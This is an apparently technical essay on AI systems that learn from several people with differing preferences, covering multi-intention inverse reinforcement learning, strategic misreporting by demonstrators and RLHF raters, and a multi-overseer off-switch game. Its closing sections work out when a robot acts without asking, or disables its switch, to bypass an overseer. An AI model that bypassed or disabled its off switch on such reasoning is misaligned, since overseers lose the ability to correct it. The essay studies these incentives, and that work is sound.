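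Here the fitted difference of 0.57 is close to the true average of 0.6, so a machine that had to choose one road for everybody would choose the one that is better on average, but only by luck. As with votes between two answers, if a small minority had a very strong preference, the fitted reward could favor the road that is worse on average.

Recordings from forks of different lengths would give some reason to suspect that drivers have different aims. The log-odds of going left are 0.57 at one mile and 1.32 at four miles, whereas a single type of driver whose preferences grow in proportion to distance would produce 2.28 at four miles. But drivers with the same aims could also produce 1.32 if they all care less about each additional mile of quiet. The mismatch is evidence of different aims only if we know how preferences grow with distance.

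### Telling the demonstrators apart

As in the repeat-question test, each person's sequence of choices contains information that pooled frequencies lose. If drivers pass two one-mile forks in a row, the pooled policy predicts that 53.8% will take the same side both times, but 60.7% actually do, because each driver's preference stays the same.

People may also persist because they dislike switching. A model whose states include the driver's last turn could explain the 60.7% perfectly by giving everyone the same taste plus a reward for repeating that turn. Economists have studied at length how to tell these two causes of persistence apart. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) proves that, under mild conditions, data can reveal how much people dislike switching without any assumption about how their lasting tastes are distributed. So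 it may be possible to recover a part of the reward that everyone shares even if their individual rewards can't be recovered.

The simplest way to recover separate rewards is to record who produced each trajectory (one continuous sequence of states and actions). Babeş-Vroman and colleagues note that these labels split the problem into ordinary ones with a single aim each. Their own method is for trajectories without labels. Like the algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues, it alternates between guessing which cluster each trajectory belongs to and refitting a reward for each cluster.

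The researchers tested the method on 12 trajectories through a small grid with puddles. The trajectories came from two experts with the same goal, only one of whom avoided the puddles. The researchers allowed five clusters, and the method found two distinct policies, with the other three clusters duplicating them. Some paths were consistent with both aims, and the method spread those over several clusters. In a driving simulator, one person imitated four kinds of driver, from one who avoided every collision to one who hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. Rewards learned by clustering served a test driver better than a single reward learned from all the data. These are easy cases because few real disagreements are this stark.

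The method assumes that each trajectory has a single aim throughout, and engineers must supply the relevant features and an upper limit on the number of aims. Later methods relax the need for that limit. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, used a statistical model with no fixed number of groups, and *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines the same idea with neural networks. Mone (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, groups similar behaviour first, then learns a reward for each group. This approach also doesn't require knowing the number of groups, but it will group together people who act alike but want different things. Scale is a further limit. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that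 most methods for multiple intentions can handle only discrete states, and cites one that sorted students using 17 discrete features.

Clustering also needs enough behaviour from each person. In the fork example, suppose we know the two types of driver and only have to assign each person to one. After one fork, the best guess is that every driver belongs to the majority, even those who went right, so we misclassify the whole 20% minority. The error falls to about 4% after ten forks and about 1% after 20.

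*Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024) proves that, in general, accuracy improves exponentially with trajectory length, and reports that one method needed 100 million three-step trajectories to get the error below 10%. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) guarantees success with trajectories whose length grows in proportion to the number of states. On a mixture of two decision processes in a grid, its method reached 96.6% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for the standard clustering procedure from a random start. Long trajectories don't help if the groups behave almost identically, and *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) formally requires that trajectories from different groups rarely look alike.

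An observer can sometimes learn how tastes are distributed in a population without learning which person has which tastes. *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (Bunting, 2022) gives conditions under which relatively short records suffice, even if tastes vary continuously and don't fall into groups. The distribution would be enough for the planner at the fork, who only needs to know how many drivers will go each way.

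### How much of the guarantee is left

The guarantee fails when demonstrations from one environment are pooled and anonymous. The fitted reward need not be equivalent to anybody's, and it can mispredict the group's behavior once the stakes change. If we know who gave each demonstration, the guarantee holds for each person separately, with the same gaps as before, as long as they behave naturally and don't deliberately mislead the machine. If we cluster the demonstrations instead, the guarantee is weaker, and how much weaker depends on how long we watch each person and how differently they act. The theorem of Rolland and colleagues still holds when experts differ in their circumstances and in known discount factors, but not when they have different rewards.

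A machine that has recovered a reward for each person may still have to combine them. If everyone has the same discount factor and the environment stays the same, averaging the recovered rewards leads to the same behaviour as averaging the true ones, because the unknown shaping terms in the recovered rewards add up to another shaping term. This assumes that λ is the same for everyone, since otherwise the more decisive people count for more. Maximin still depends on the unknown part of each reward, as it did with comparisons.

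Differences in patience undo the advantage of averaging. If Ana's discount factor is 0.9, the bonus of 9 for turning onto the bridge and the later charge of 10 cancel for her. If the machine plans for the whole group with a discount factor of 0.5, the charge is worth only 5 at the time of the turn, which leaves a net bonus of 4 for a bridge that nobody cares about.

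## Do assistance games still work when the humans want different things?

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as they would if the robot weren't there. In an assistance game, the human knows that the robot is learning and can change their behaviour to influence it. A single human gains by making the robot's estimate of their preferences more accurate, but when the robot serves several humans, each may gain by making that estimate less accurate.

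### Why a single human teaches

In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, only the human knows θ, which describes what the human values. Both players know in advance how likely each possible θ is, and each sees the other's actions.

In the office-supplies example, the human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose Ana's θ is 0.49 this time, so a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, because they are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But a robot that expected her to do this would conclude from two staples that θ was below 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

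In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth as much as 51 of each item. The researchers also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards, and the robot learned the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that only maximized reward.

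*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a related result for humans who send the robot messages about their preferences. An honest message is always the human's best choice because the robot maximises the human's utility.

The shared reward also makes planning easier. When two players have different information, the time needed to find their best joint strategy can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by imagining a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The coordinator is then the only decision-maker, and its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard form of planning under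 uncertainty. The robot can therefore act optimally by tracking only the current state and its updated probabilities for θ.

The reduced problem can still be large. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the human's full information to cut the computation by an exponential factor.

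Recent work still assumes a single reward. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly. In the long run, their efficient learning methods earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best joint strategy would have earned. They also proved that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) likewise looks for one team strategy that maximises one human's return.

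### What a second human changes

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several humans with different rewards. The robot maximises an aggregate of those rewards (the sum, in the paper's analysis), while each human maximises their own.

Suppose the robot asks Ana and Chloe for their values of θ and then maximises their total reward. Ana's θ is 0.9 and Chloe's is 0.2:

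| | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's reward | 81 | 50 | 9 |
| Chloe's reward | 18 | 50 | 72 |
| True total | 99 | 100 | 81 |
| Total if Ana claims θ = 1 | 108 | 100 | 72 |

If both are honest, the robot makes 50 of each. If Ana claims to care only about paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips, which raises her reward from 50 to 81 and lowers Chloe's from 50 to 18. The argument for teaching assumed that the robot and the human have the same payoff. Here the robot's payoff is the sum of Ana's and Chloe's rewards, so Ana can be worse off when the robot estimates her preferences more accurately.

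The reduction to a single planner fails for the same reason. If Ana and Chloe both cared only about the total, a coordinator could still plan for everyone, although the problem would be larger, with 100 possible pairs of values instead of ten values of θ, and neither woman would have the full information that Malik and colleagues' shortcut requires. But Ana cares about her own reward, so she would ignore any instruction to reveal θ truthfully. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program even one human to follow a coordinated plan, but a single human has nothing to gain by departing from the best plan, and Ana does. The reduction still gives the best result that a perfectly obedient group could achieve, but it no longer predicts what self-interested people will do.

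### Gibbard's theorem

Very few rules for combining people's demonstrations can solve the problem. This follows from a theorem the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978. He called a procedure *straightforward* if each person always has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. If people may have any preferences, then under a technical condition every straightforward procedure is a random mixture of one-person choices and two-option choices. In a one-person choice, one person picks from a menu, which may include lotteries. In a two-option choice, everyone may have a say, but only two outcomes are possible.

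Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's theorem to robots by treating demonstrations as votes. Each person demonstrates a trajectory, and the robot responds with a trajectory, possibly chosen at random. Because there are finitely many trajectories, the theorem covers any method the robot might use to choose its trajectory based on the demonstrations. Unless the method is one of Gibbard's mixtures, someone's best demonstration will sometimes depend on what the others demonstrate.

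Some of these mixtures are reasonable. Picking a person at random and doing what they want gives everyone equal influence and no reason to lie. But it can miss good compromises. Suppose two people value three actions like this:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Action 2 has the highest total, but it is nobody's favourite, so a randomly chosen person never picks it. Honesty doesn't help if people only demonstrate their favourites. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that watches people choose and then commits to an action. The robot can learn to act without any loss if it watches one person who always chooses their favourite, but with several such people, the loss can keep growing in proportion to how long the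 robot acts.

### Misleading a robot that matches features

Fickinger and colleagues showed that working out a good lie can be easy when the robot uses feature matching, a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, so difficulty may not stop people from exploiting these opportunities. Features are measurable properties of a trajectory, such as the time spent on each type of square in a grid. The robot pools everyone's demonstrations and fits a reward under which its own expected features equal the demonstrations' average.

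A person who wants the robot to end up with particular features can work backwards from the average. With N demonstrators, the ideal demonstration has these features:

$$N \times (\text{the features they want}) - (\text{the sum of the others' features}).$$

Suppose the only feature is a robot's speed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ana wants 0.6, while Ben wants 1.0 and demonstrates it. If Ana honestly demonstrates 0.6, the robot travels at the mean of the two demonstrations, 0.8. If she instead demonstrates 2 × 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2, the mean is 0.6. Ben would like to demonstrate 1.8 to bring the mean back to 1.0, but the scale stops at 1. Without that limit, Ana would respond to 1.8 with −0.6, Ben would respond with 2.6, and neither would have a reason to stop.

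Ana has less influence in a larger group. If nine other people all demonstrate 1.0, she would have to demonstrate −3 to bring the mean down to 0.6. The best she can do is demonstrate 0, which lowers the mean to 0.90 from the 0.96 that honesty would give. A large bloc exaggerating together could still move the mean a long way.

In a realistic environment, the ideal features may not correspond to any possible trajectory. Fickinger and colleagues therefore search for the closest feasible trajectory, a least-squares problem solvable in polynomial time. The search was fast in their small grid world. In one example from the earlier version of the paper, whether a person's best demonstration was honest depended on which partner they faced, as Gibbard's theorem would lead us to expect.

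Their formula is almost the same as one that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use to generate helpful demonstrations. With only one human (N = 1), there are no other people's features to subtract, so the demonstrator teaches well by aiming for exactly the features they want the robot to learn. When there are several humans, a demonstrator using the same calculation subtracts the others' features and so manipulates what the robot learns.

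To make this calculation, Ana must know how the robot learns and what the others will demonstrate, and few users have this information. But users can exaggerate crudely without knowing much. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages. Tay shows that users will manipulate a system that learns from them, although people who want offensive entertainment are an unusual case of principals who disagree.

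### Misleading ratings

Raters who compare answers can also gain by misreporting. An and Du warn that annotators will behave strategically once they understand the aggregation rule. In the necklace example with five raters, Borda count chose the short answer (S) with seven wins, ahead of the long answer (L) with six and the question (Q) with two. Three of the raters prefer L to S and S to Q. If one of them falsely ranks S last, S and L tie at six. If two do, L wins six to five.

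Raters can also gain by appearing more certain than they are. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies standard training on pooled votes between two answers, assuming rewards are weighted sums of known features. If users ask the same mix of questions raters saw, the trained system affects everyone's average welfare as if it picked a random rater for each question and copied that rater's choice. Suppose there are two raters, and Ana picks the long answer 90% of the time while Ben picks it 10% of the time. The system then gives the long answer 50% of the time. If Ana always picked it, the share would rise to 55%, which she would prefer.

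Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that raters no longer gain by misreporting once they are perfectly consistent, because Ana already picks the long answer every time and cannot exaggerate her preference. This requires the system to give each answer about as often as raters vote for it. If further training makes it always give the highest-ranked answer, raters can again gain by ranking a strong rival to their preferred answer last.

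*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a method estimates each rater's reward separately and maximises the average, one strategic rater can make the resulting system almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, a rater who disagrees strongly with everyone else gains influence by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody. Raters can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which repeatedly serves the worst-off group.

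A *strategyproof* method, under which nobody can gain by misreporting, can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a version of Gibbard's theorem to prove that, in the worst case, such a method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. Suppose ten raters each have a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. Choosing a random rater's favourite yields an average of 0.1, about a tenth of what the compromise would give.

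These results concern raters' incentives and don't measure how raters behave. A paid annotator who never uses the finished system has little reason to manipulate it, while a political campaign whose supporters rate answers about their candidate has much more.

### Making honesty worthwhile

Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from demonstrations that matter to the people who give them. Someone who drives slowly to influence a robot's speed also arrives late. If c is the weight a person puts on the direct results of their own demonstration, they maximise

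$$c \times (\text{reward from their demonstration}) + (\text{reward from the robot's action}).$$

Suppose each person makes a single choice and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. A person who chooses anything but their favourite loses at least c, and can gain at most M by influencing the robot. If c is greater than M, they should choose their favourite whatever rule the robot uses. If rewards aren't whole numbers, c must exceed M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's favourite and their next-best option. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem, which assumes that people care only about the final outcome.

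A smaller c still reduces the incentive to mislead. Fickinger and colleagues considered three voters choosing among three options, with a random draw to break ties. Each voter's utilities add up to 1, so a three-way tie is worth a third to everyone. Suppose Ana values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and one of the other voters votes for her second choice and the other for her third. An honest vote from Ana would produce a three-way tie, so she does better by voting for her second choice, which then wins and is worth 0.4 to her.

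Now suppose that she also receives the option she votes for, with c = 1. Honesty gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and lying gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she should be honest. The share of possible utilities for which a voter can sometimes gain by lying falls from 1/3 to 1/9. For example, if Ana valued her second choice at 0.45 and her third at 0.05, she would still gain by lying, which would give her 0.9.

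This approach is limited because c tends to be small when the robot is useful. In the office-supplies example, the human makes two items and the robot makes at least 90. In Fickinger and colleagues' grid world, the strategic person had an incentive to be honest only when c was above 100. Collecting demonstrations from people's real work is therefore most promising when the system affects each person much less than the work itself does.

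Real consequences can also lead people to reveal more than their favourites. In another of Fickinger and colleagues' mechanisms, people take turns choosing an action, and the robot carries out each choice only if that person hasn't made it before. Impatient people will start with their favourite and work down the list, which reveals their rankings and lets the robot notice a compromise. The robot sometimes stops early and acts at random. In the worst case, the best possible total exceeds the mechanism's total by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of actions.

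#### Taking the median

Gibbard's theorem also doesn't apply if people's preferences have a simple enough structure. Preferences on a scale are *single-peaked* if each person has an ideal point and likes options less the further the options are from it in either direction. The robot can then use the median of the ideal points people report.

Suppose Chloe wants a speed of 0.3, Ana wants 0.6 and Ben wants 1.0. The median is 0.6. If Chloe claims to want 0, the median stays the same because her report is still the lowest. She could change it only by reporting more than 0.6, which would raise the speed and make things worse for her. Likewise, Ben could change it only by reporting less than 0.6, which would lower the speed and make things worse for him. Ana already has what she wants. With only Ana and Ben, designers could add a fixed third vote, at 0.5 for example, and the median would again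 be 0.6.

The median ignores how strongly people feel, and it loses its guarantee if preferences have more than one peak. For example, someone might like a road to be either very quiet or very fast and dislike anything in between. Fickinger and colleagues think real tasks often produce rewards with several peaks, so they don't rely on this approach.

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to reward models. Their method estimates each rater's weights on a set of features, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy cautiously to allow for estimation error. It assumes that each feature's average level can be adjusted without affecting the others, since otherwise a rater could misreport one weight to influence another feature. Under this assumption, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes.

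They also proved that the policy approaches the best average welfare as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. This part of the proof requires the median rater's weights to approach the average weights. That condition fails in the earlier 80/20 example, where the median preference favours one answer and the average favours the other, however many raters there are.

#### Voting on one question at a time

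Wojtowicz and colleagues obtain additional strategyproof rules by assuming that the system chooses between only two options on each question and that each person's welfare adds up across questions. A separate majority vote on each question is then strategyproof, as is following a randomly chosen person. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because each vote involves only two options.

These votes also don't measure how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that following the preferences of one randomly chosen person can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare, because a small group may care a great deal about something that the majority mildly opposes. They then calculated the loss for real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers, the last from 2,387 annotators. In all four cases, the loss was a limited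 fraction of the best total welfare, because no conflict was as extreme as the one in the proof.

### When people disagree about what will happen

People who share a robot may also have different beliefs about the world. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) asked how a robot should act for two such principals who want a *Pareto-optimal* policy, one that can't be made better for either of them without making it worse for the other. Each principal judges the policy by their own beliefs.

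In their example, two people, here called Ana and Ben, own a robot that will divide a cake whose colour nobody has seen. Each values the whole cake at 30, half of it at 20 and none at 0. Ana is 90% sure the cake is red, and Ben is 90% sure it is green. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If the robot instead promises the whole cake to Ana when it is red and to Ben when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the policy that depends on the cake's colour, even though they don't care about the colour itself.

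A robot that gives the two people's utilities fixed weights cannot offer both of them an expected utility of 27. It splits the cake if neither weight is more than two-thirds, and otherwise gives the whole cake to the person with the larger weight. The cake's colour can affect its choice only when the options tie, and even then it cannot give both people an expected 27.

Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal policy multiplies each person's weight by the probability that they had given to whatever the robot then observes. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights and the cake is red. Their new weights are in the ratio

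$$0.5 \times 0.9 : 0.5 \times 0.1 = 9 : 1.$$

Giving Ana the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20 and giving it all to Ben scores 3. The robot therefore gives it to Ana, as promised.

The proof reduces the two-principal problem to a single planning problem, much as the coordinator did for a human and a robot. Because the robot can choose randomly between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the utilities that Ana and Ben each expect. This sum equals the robot's expected payoff in an imaginary world where a hidden coin toss, with probabilities equal to the weights, decides whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. As the robot observes more, it updates its probabilities for the coin by Bayes' rule, and these become the new weights. If Ana and Ben have the same beliefs, observations don't change these probabilities, so the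 weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Small differences in belief can eventually have large effects on people's weights. Suppose Ana thinks it rains on 60% of days, Ben thinks 50%, and Ana is right. If they start with equal weights and 60 of the first 100 days are wet, Ana's weight will be about 7.5 times Ben's. After a year at the same rate, it will be about 1,550 times his.

### Would principals accept this?

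Both have good reason to accept such a policy at the start, because each expects to win the bet and so do better than under any fixed weights that would treat them equally. Critch and Russell hope that these policies would make sharing an AI system more attractive than building separate ones. Their main concern is an arms race in which countries that cannot agree on a joint system hurry to build their own and neglect safety.

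The agreement is less attractive to whoever turns out to be wrong. Critch and Russell say the principals must remain willing to uphold it after the bets have settled. They also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Ana might reasonably become less confident when she learns that Ben is 90% sure of the opposite, which would shrink the gain from betting. The assumption also sets aside the problem of misreporting, since Ana cannot lie about beliefs that Ben and the robot already know.

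Some economists and philosophers deny that both people's consent is enough to justify such a bet. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that agreement shouldn't bind a group's decision when people agree for incompatible reasons. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, distinguish tastes from beliefs. Nobody has made a mistake if Ana trades paperclips for staples because she prefers staples, but when two people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken.

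They propose that one option should count as better for everyone only if everyone prefers it and some shared belief could justify each person's preference. The cake bet fails this test because no single probability of red could justify both preferences. Ana should prefer the bet to half the cake only if that probability is above two-thirds, and Ben only if it is below one-third.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show that, under their restricted version of the Pareto condition, a group should use a weighted average of its members' utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs. With equal weights, the robot would put the chance of a red cake at 50% and split the cake. Ana and Ben would each receive 20 and, by their own beliefs, give up 7.

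The choice between the two approaches depends partly on what the principals are sharing. If they are dividing the profits of a joint venture, they may be happy to bet on their forecasts, as investors do. A rule that gives nearly everything to the better forecaster is harder to defend when the robot provides something they both need, such as medical care. Even if both accepted the rule in advance, it could leave one of them without care because of a wrong forecast.

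Critch and Russell also assume that the principals have no control over the robot once it is running, and leave the case where they do to future work. A principal whose weight had fallen to almost nothing would have a strong reason to interfere.

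## Will a machine still accept being switched off when its overseers disagree?

People who share a robot may want to switch it off. A robot with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proves that a robot in an assistance game has a reason to leave its switch working if it is unsure what the human wants and the human chooses well. The proof assumes that the robot maximises the reward of the same person who holds the switch.

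### One rational overseer

Suppose a robot that makes office supplies is considering whether to run its machines overnight. The plan is worth U to the human, who knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the switch, it can announce the plan and wait, or it can switch itself off. The human has a say only if it waits:

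| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets the plan go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

These are the payoffs to the human and to the robot, since they share one reward. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better alternative. A rational human presses exactly when U is negative, and in that case

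$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[-U\,\mathbf{1}_{U<0}],\ \ \mathbb{E}[U\,\mathbf{1}_{U>0}]\,\big\},$$

where the symbol **1** equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the harm that waiting avoids compared with acting at once. The second is the benefit that waiting gains compared with switching off. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative.

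If the overnight run is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to Ana, acting at once is worth 0 on average and waiting is worth 0.5. Waiting is still better if the robot is 99% sure the run is worth +1, since acting is then worth 0.98 and waiting 0.99.

The robot gains from waiting only because Ana's decision depends on U. If lightning controlled the switch instead, and were as likely to hit it on a good plan as on a bad one, waiting could never beat the better alternative. The argument also assumes that waiting carries no penalty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged, that a robot able to learn about U in some other way may do better to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

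### An overseer who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

They model mistakes by supposing that the human lets the plan go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). A larger β means more mistakes here, whereas in the results on distortion it meant more decisive choices. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact point at which deference ends if the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives if and only if

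$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

For positive μ, the proof rewrites the gain from waiting as a negative factor times the average of an odd function, one whose values at x and −x cancel. The average is over a bell curve centred on μ − σ²/(2β). This average is zero when the curve is centred on zero, so the gain changes sign exactly at μ = σ²/(2β).

With σ = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 0.5. A robot that expects the plan to be worth 0.48 should wait, because waiting is worth 0.49. If β doubles, the limit falls to 0.25 and the same robot should act without asking. Greater uncertainty raises the limit, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that designers represent a robot's uncertainty accurately. They warn against exaggerating it, because a robot that is too unsure what people want is of little use.

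*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) simulated 1,000 robots that each learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only one best estimate of those preferences, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred to the person.

Mistakes and disagreement are equivalent in this calculation. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) proves that we can represent a person who sometimes presses the switch wrongly as a rational person who sometimes has exactly the opposite preferences. The robot's decision depends only on how well the switch tracks the reward it is maximising.

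Mistakes are easier to correct, however, because random errors tend to cancel when more people vote, while systematic disagreement remains.

### Two overseers and one switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left "adding a second human" to future work, and so did Agrawal and colleagues nine years after the original conference paper. Nobody seems to have published a solution, so the calculation below is new, but it changes only one step of the original proof.

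Suppose the robot serves both Ana and Ben and maximises the average of their rewards. (This leads to the same choices as maximising the sum, as the robot does in the games of Fickinger and colleagues.) Only Ana holds the switch. The overnight run is still worth +1 or −1 to her with equal odds, and it is worth +3 to Ben, who needs the supplies by morning. Ana is perfectly rational and presses whenever her own reward would be negative:

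| Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Average | What Ana does if the robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +3 | 2 | Lets the plan go ahead |
| −1 | +3 | 1 | Presses the switch |

Acting at once is worth 1.5 on average, while waiting is worth 1.0 because Ana stops the plan half the time. The robot therefore acts without waiting for Ana, even though she is perfectly rational. If it served Ana alone, it would gain 0.5 by waiting.

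To see what has changed in the proof, let U₁ be Ana's reward, U₂ Ben's, and V their average. The incentive to defer is now

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[-V\,\mathbf{1}_{U_1<0}],\ \ \mathbb{E}[V\,\mathbf{1}_{U_1>0}]\,\big\}.$$

In the original theorem, the same variable determined both the robot's payoff and the human's decision, so the human stopped only plans with a negative payoff. Now the robot's payoff depends on V, while the human's decision depends on U₁. Ana stops a plan with an average value of +1, which makes the first term −0.5.

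The standard remedy is to make the robot more uncertain, but this doesn't help if the uncertainty is about Ben's reward. Suppose the plan is worth +13 or −7 to him with equal odds, regardless of what it is worth to Ana. His expected reward is still 3, so the robot still prefers acting, worth 1.5, to waiting, worth 1.0. The plan could now do Ben serious harm, but the robot would learn nothing about that from Ana's decision. If Ben held the switch instead, waiting would be worth 3.25 and the robot would defer to him.

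#### Is the robot wrong to bypass Ana?

The robot is right by its own objective, because Ben gains more than Ana stands to lose. If Ana controls the switch, she can block plans that are better for the two of them together, so someone who thinks the robot should serve both equally has some reason to welcome the result.

But people also want an off switch in case the robot's beliefs are wrong. Suppose the robot is sure that Ben's reward is +3 when it is really −3. Acting is then worth −1.5 and waiting −0.5, so bypassing Ana loses 1.0, twice what it gains when the robot is right. A robot with accurate probabilities would wait if the chance of −3 were between one-third and two-thirds, and switch itself off if the chance were higher. An overconfident robot would act anyway, and would also have removed the means of correcting it. Some designs, such as the one in *Core Safety Values for Provably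 Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), avoid this calculation by ranking deference above every other goal.

### How much agreement does deference need?

Suppose the robot's beliefs about U₁ and U₂ follow bell curves with mean zero, the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ. When the two people tend to like the same plans, ρ is close to 1, and when one tends to like what the other dislikes, it is close to −1. If Ana's reward turns out to be U₁, the best estimate of Ben's is ρU₁, so the best estimate of their average is (1 + ρ)U₁/2. Multiplying the one-person incentive, σ/√(2π), by (1 + ρ)/2 gives

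$$\Delta = \frac{(1+\rho)\,\sigma}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

| Correlation between Ana's and Ben's rewards | Incentive to defer to Ana |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40σ |
| 0.5 | 0.30σ |
| 0 | 0.20σ |
| −0.5 | 0.10σ |
| −1 | 0 |

In this symmetrical case, disagreement gradually weakens the incentive to defer but never makes it negative, and a larger group weakens it further. With ten people whose rewards are unrelated, the incentive to defer to the one who holds the switch is 0.04σ, a tenth of its one-person value, and even a small loss from waiting could outweigh it.

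The guarantee can fail completely if the robot expects the plan to suit one person better than the other. Keep Ana's mean at zero and let Ben's be m. The incentive becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{(1+\rho)\,\sigma}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} - \frac{|m|}{4}.$$

The new term appears because Ana presses the off switch half the time, and each press loses the m/2 that Ben's expected reward adds to the average. With σ = 1 and no correlation, the incentive to ask turns negative once m is above about 0.8, and the robot acts without asking. If m is below about −0.8, the robot switches itself off without asking, because Ana would allow too many plans that harm Ben.

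This can happen even when the two rewards are perfectly correlated. With ρ = 1, Ben's reward is always Ana's plus m, so Ana and Ben rank the plan's possible outcomes in the same order. But they still disagree about whether to go ahead when Ana's reward is slightly negative and Ben's is positive, and the robot bypasses Ana once m is above about 1.6.

Differences in what people have at stake can also reverse the incentive to defer, even if both means are zero. If the standard deviations are σ₁ for Ana and σ₂ for Ben, and their correlation is ρ, the incentive is (σ₁ + ρσ₂)/(2√(2π)). Suppose σ₂ is three times σ₁ and ρ is −0.5. The incentive is then about −0.10σ₁, because the plans Ana allows are on average bad for the pair and the plans she stops are on average good for them. In this case, making the robot more uncertain about Ben would reduce its incentive to defer, which is the opposite of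 what happens with a single human.

### Which group decisions keep the theorem true?

The theorem holds unchanged if someone presses the switch exactly when the average reward is negative, because every step of the original proof still works with V in place of U. This condition is met if the whole group decides by its average reward, or if the person holding the switch has a reward that always has the same sign as the average. Ana would be such a person if she always had more at stake than Ben, whatever his preferences.

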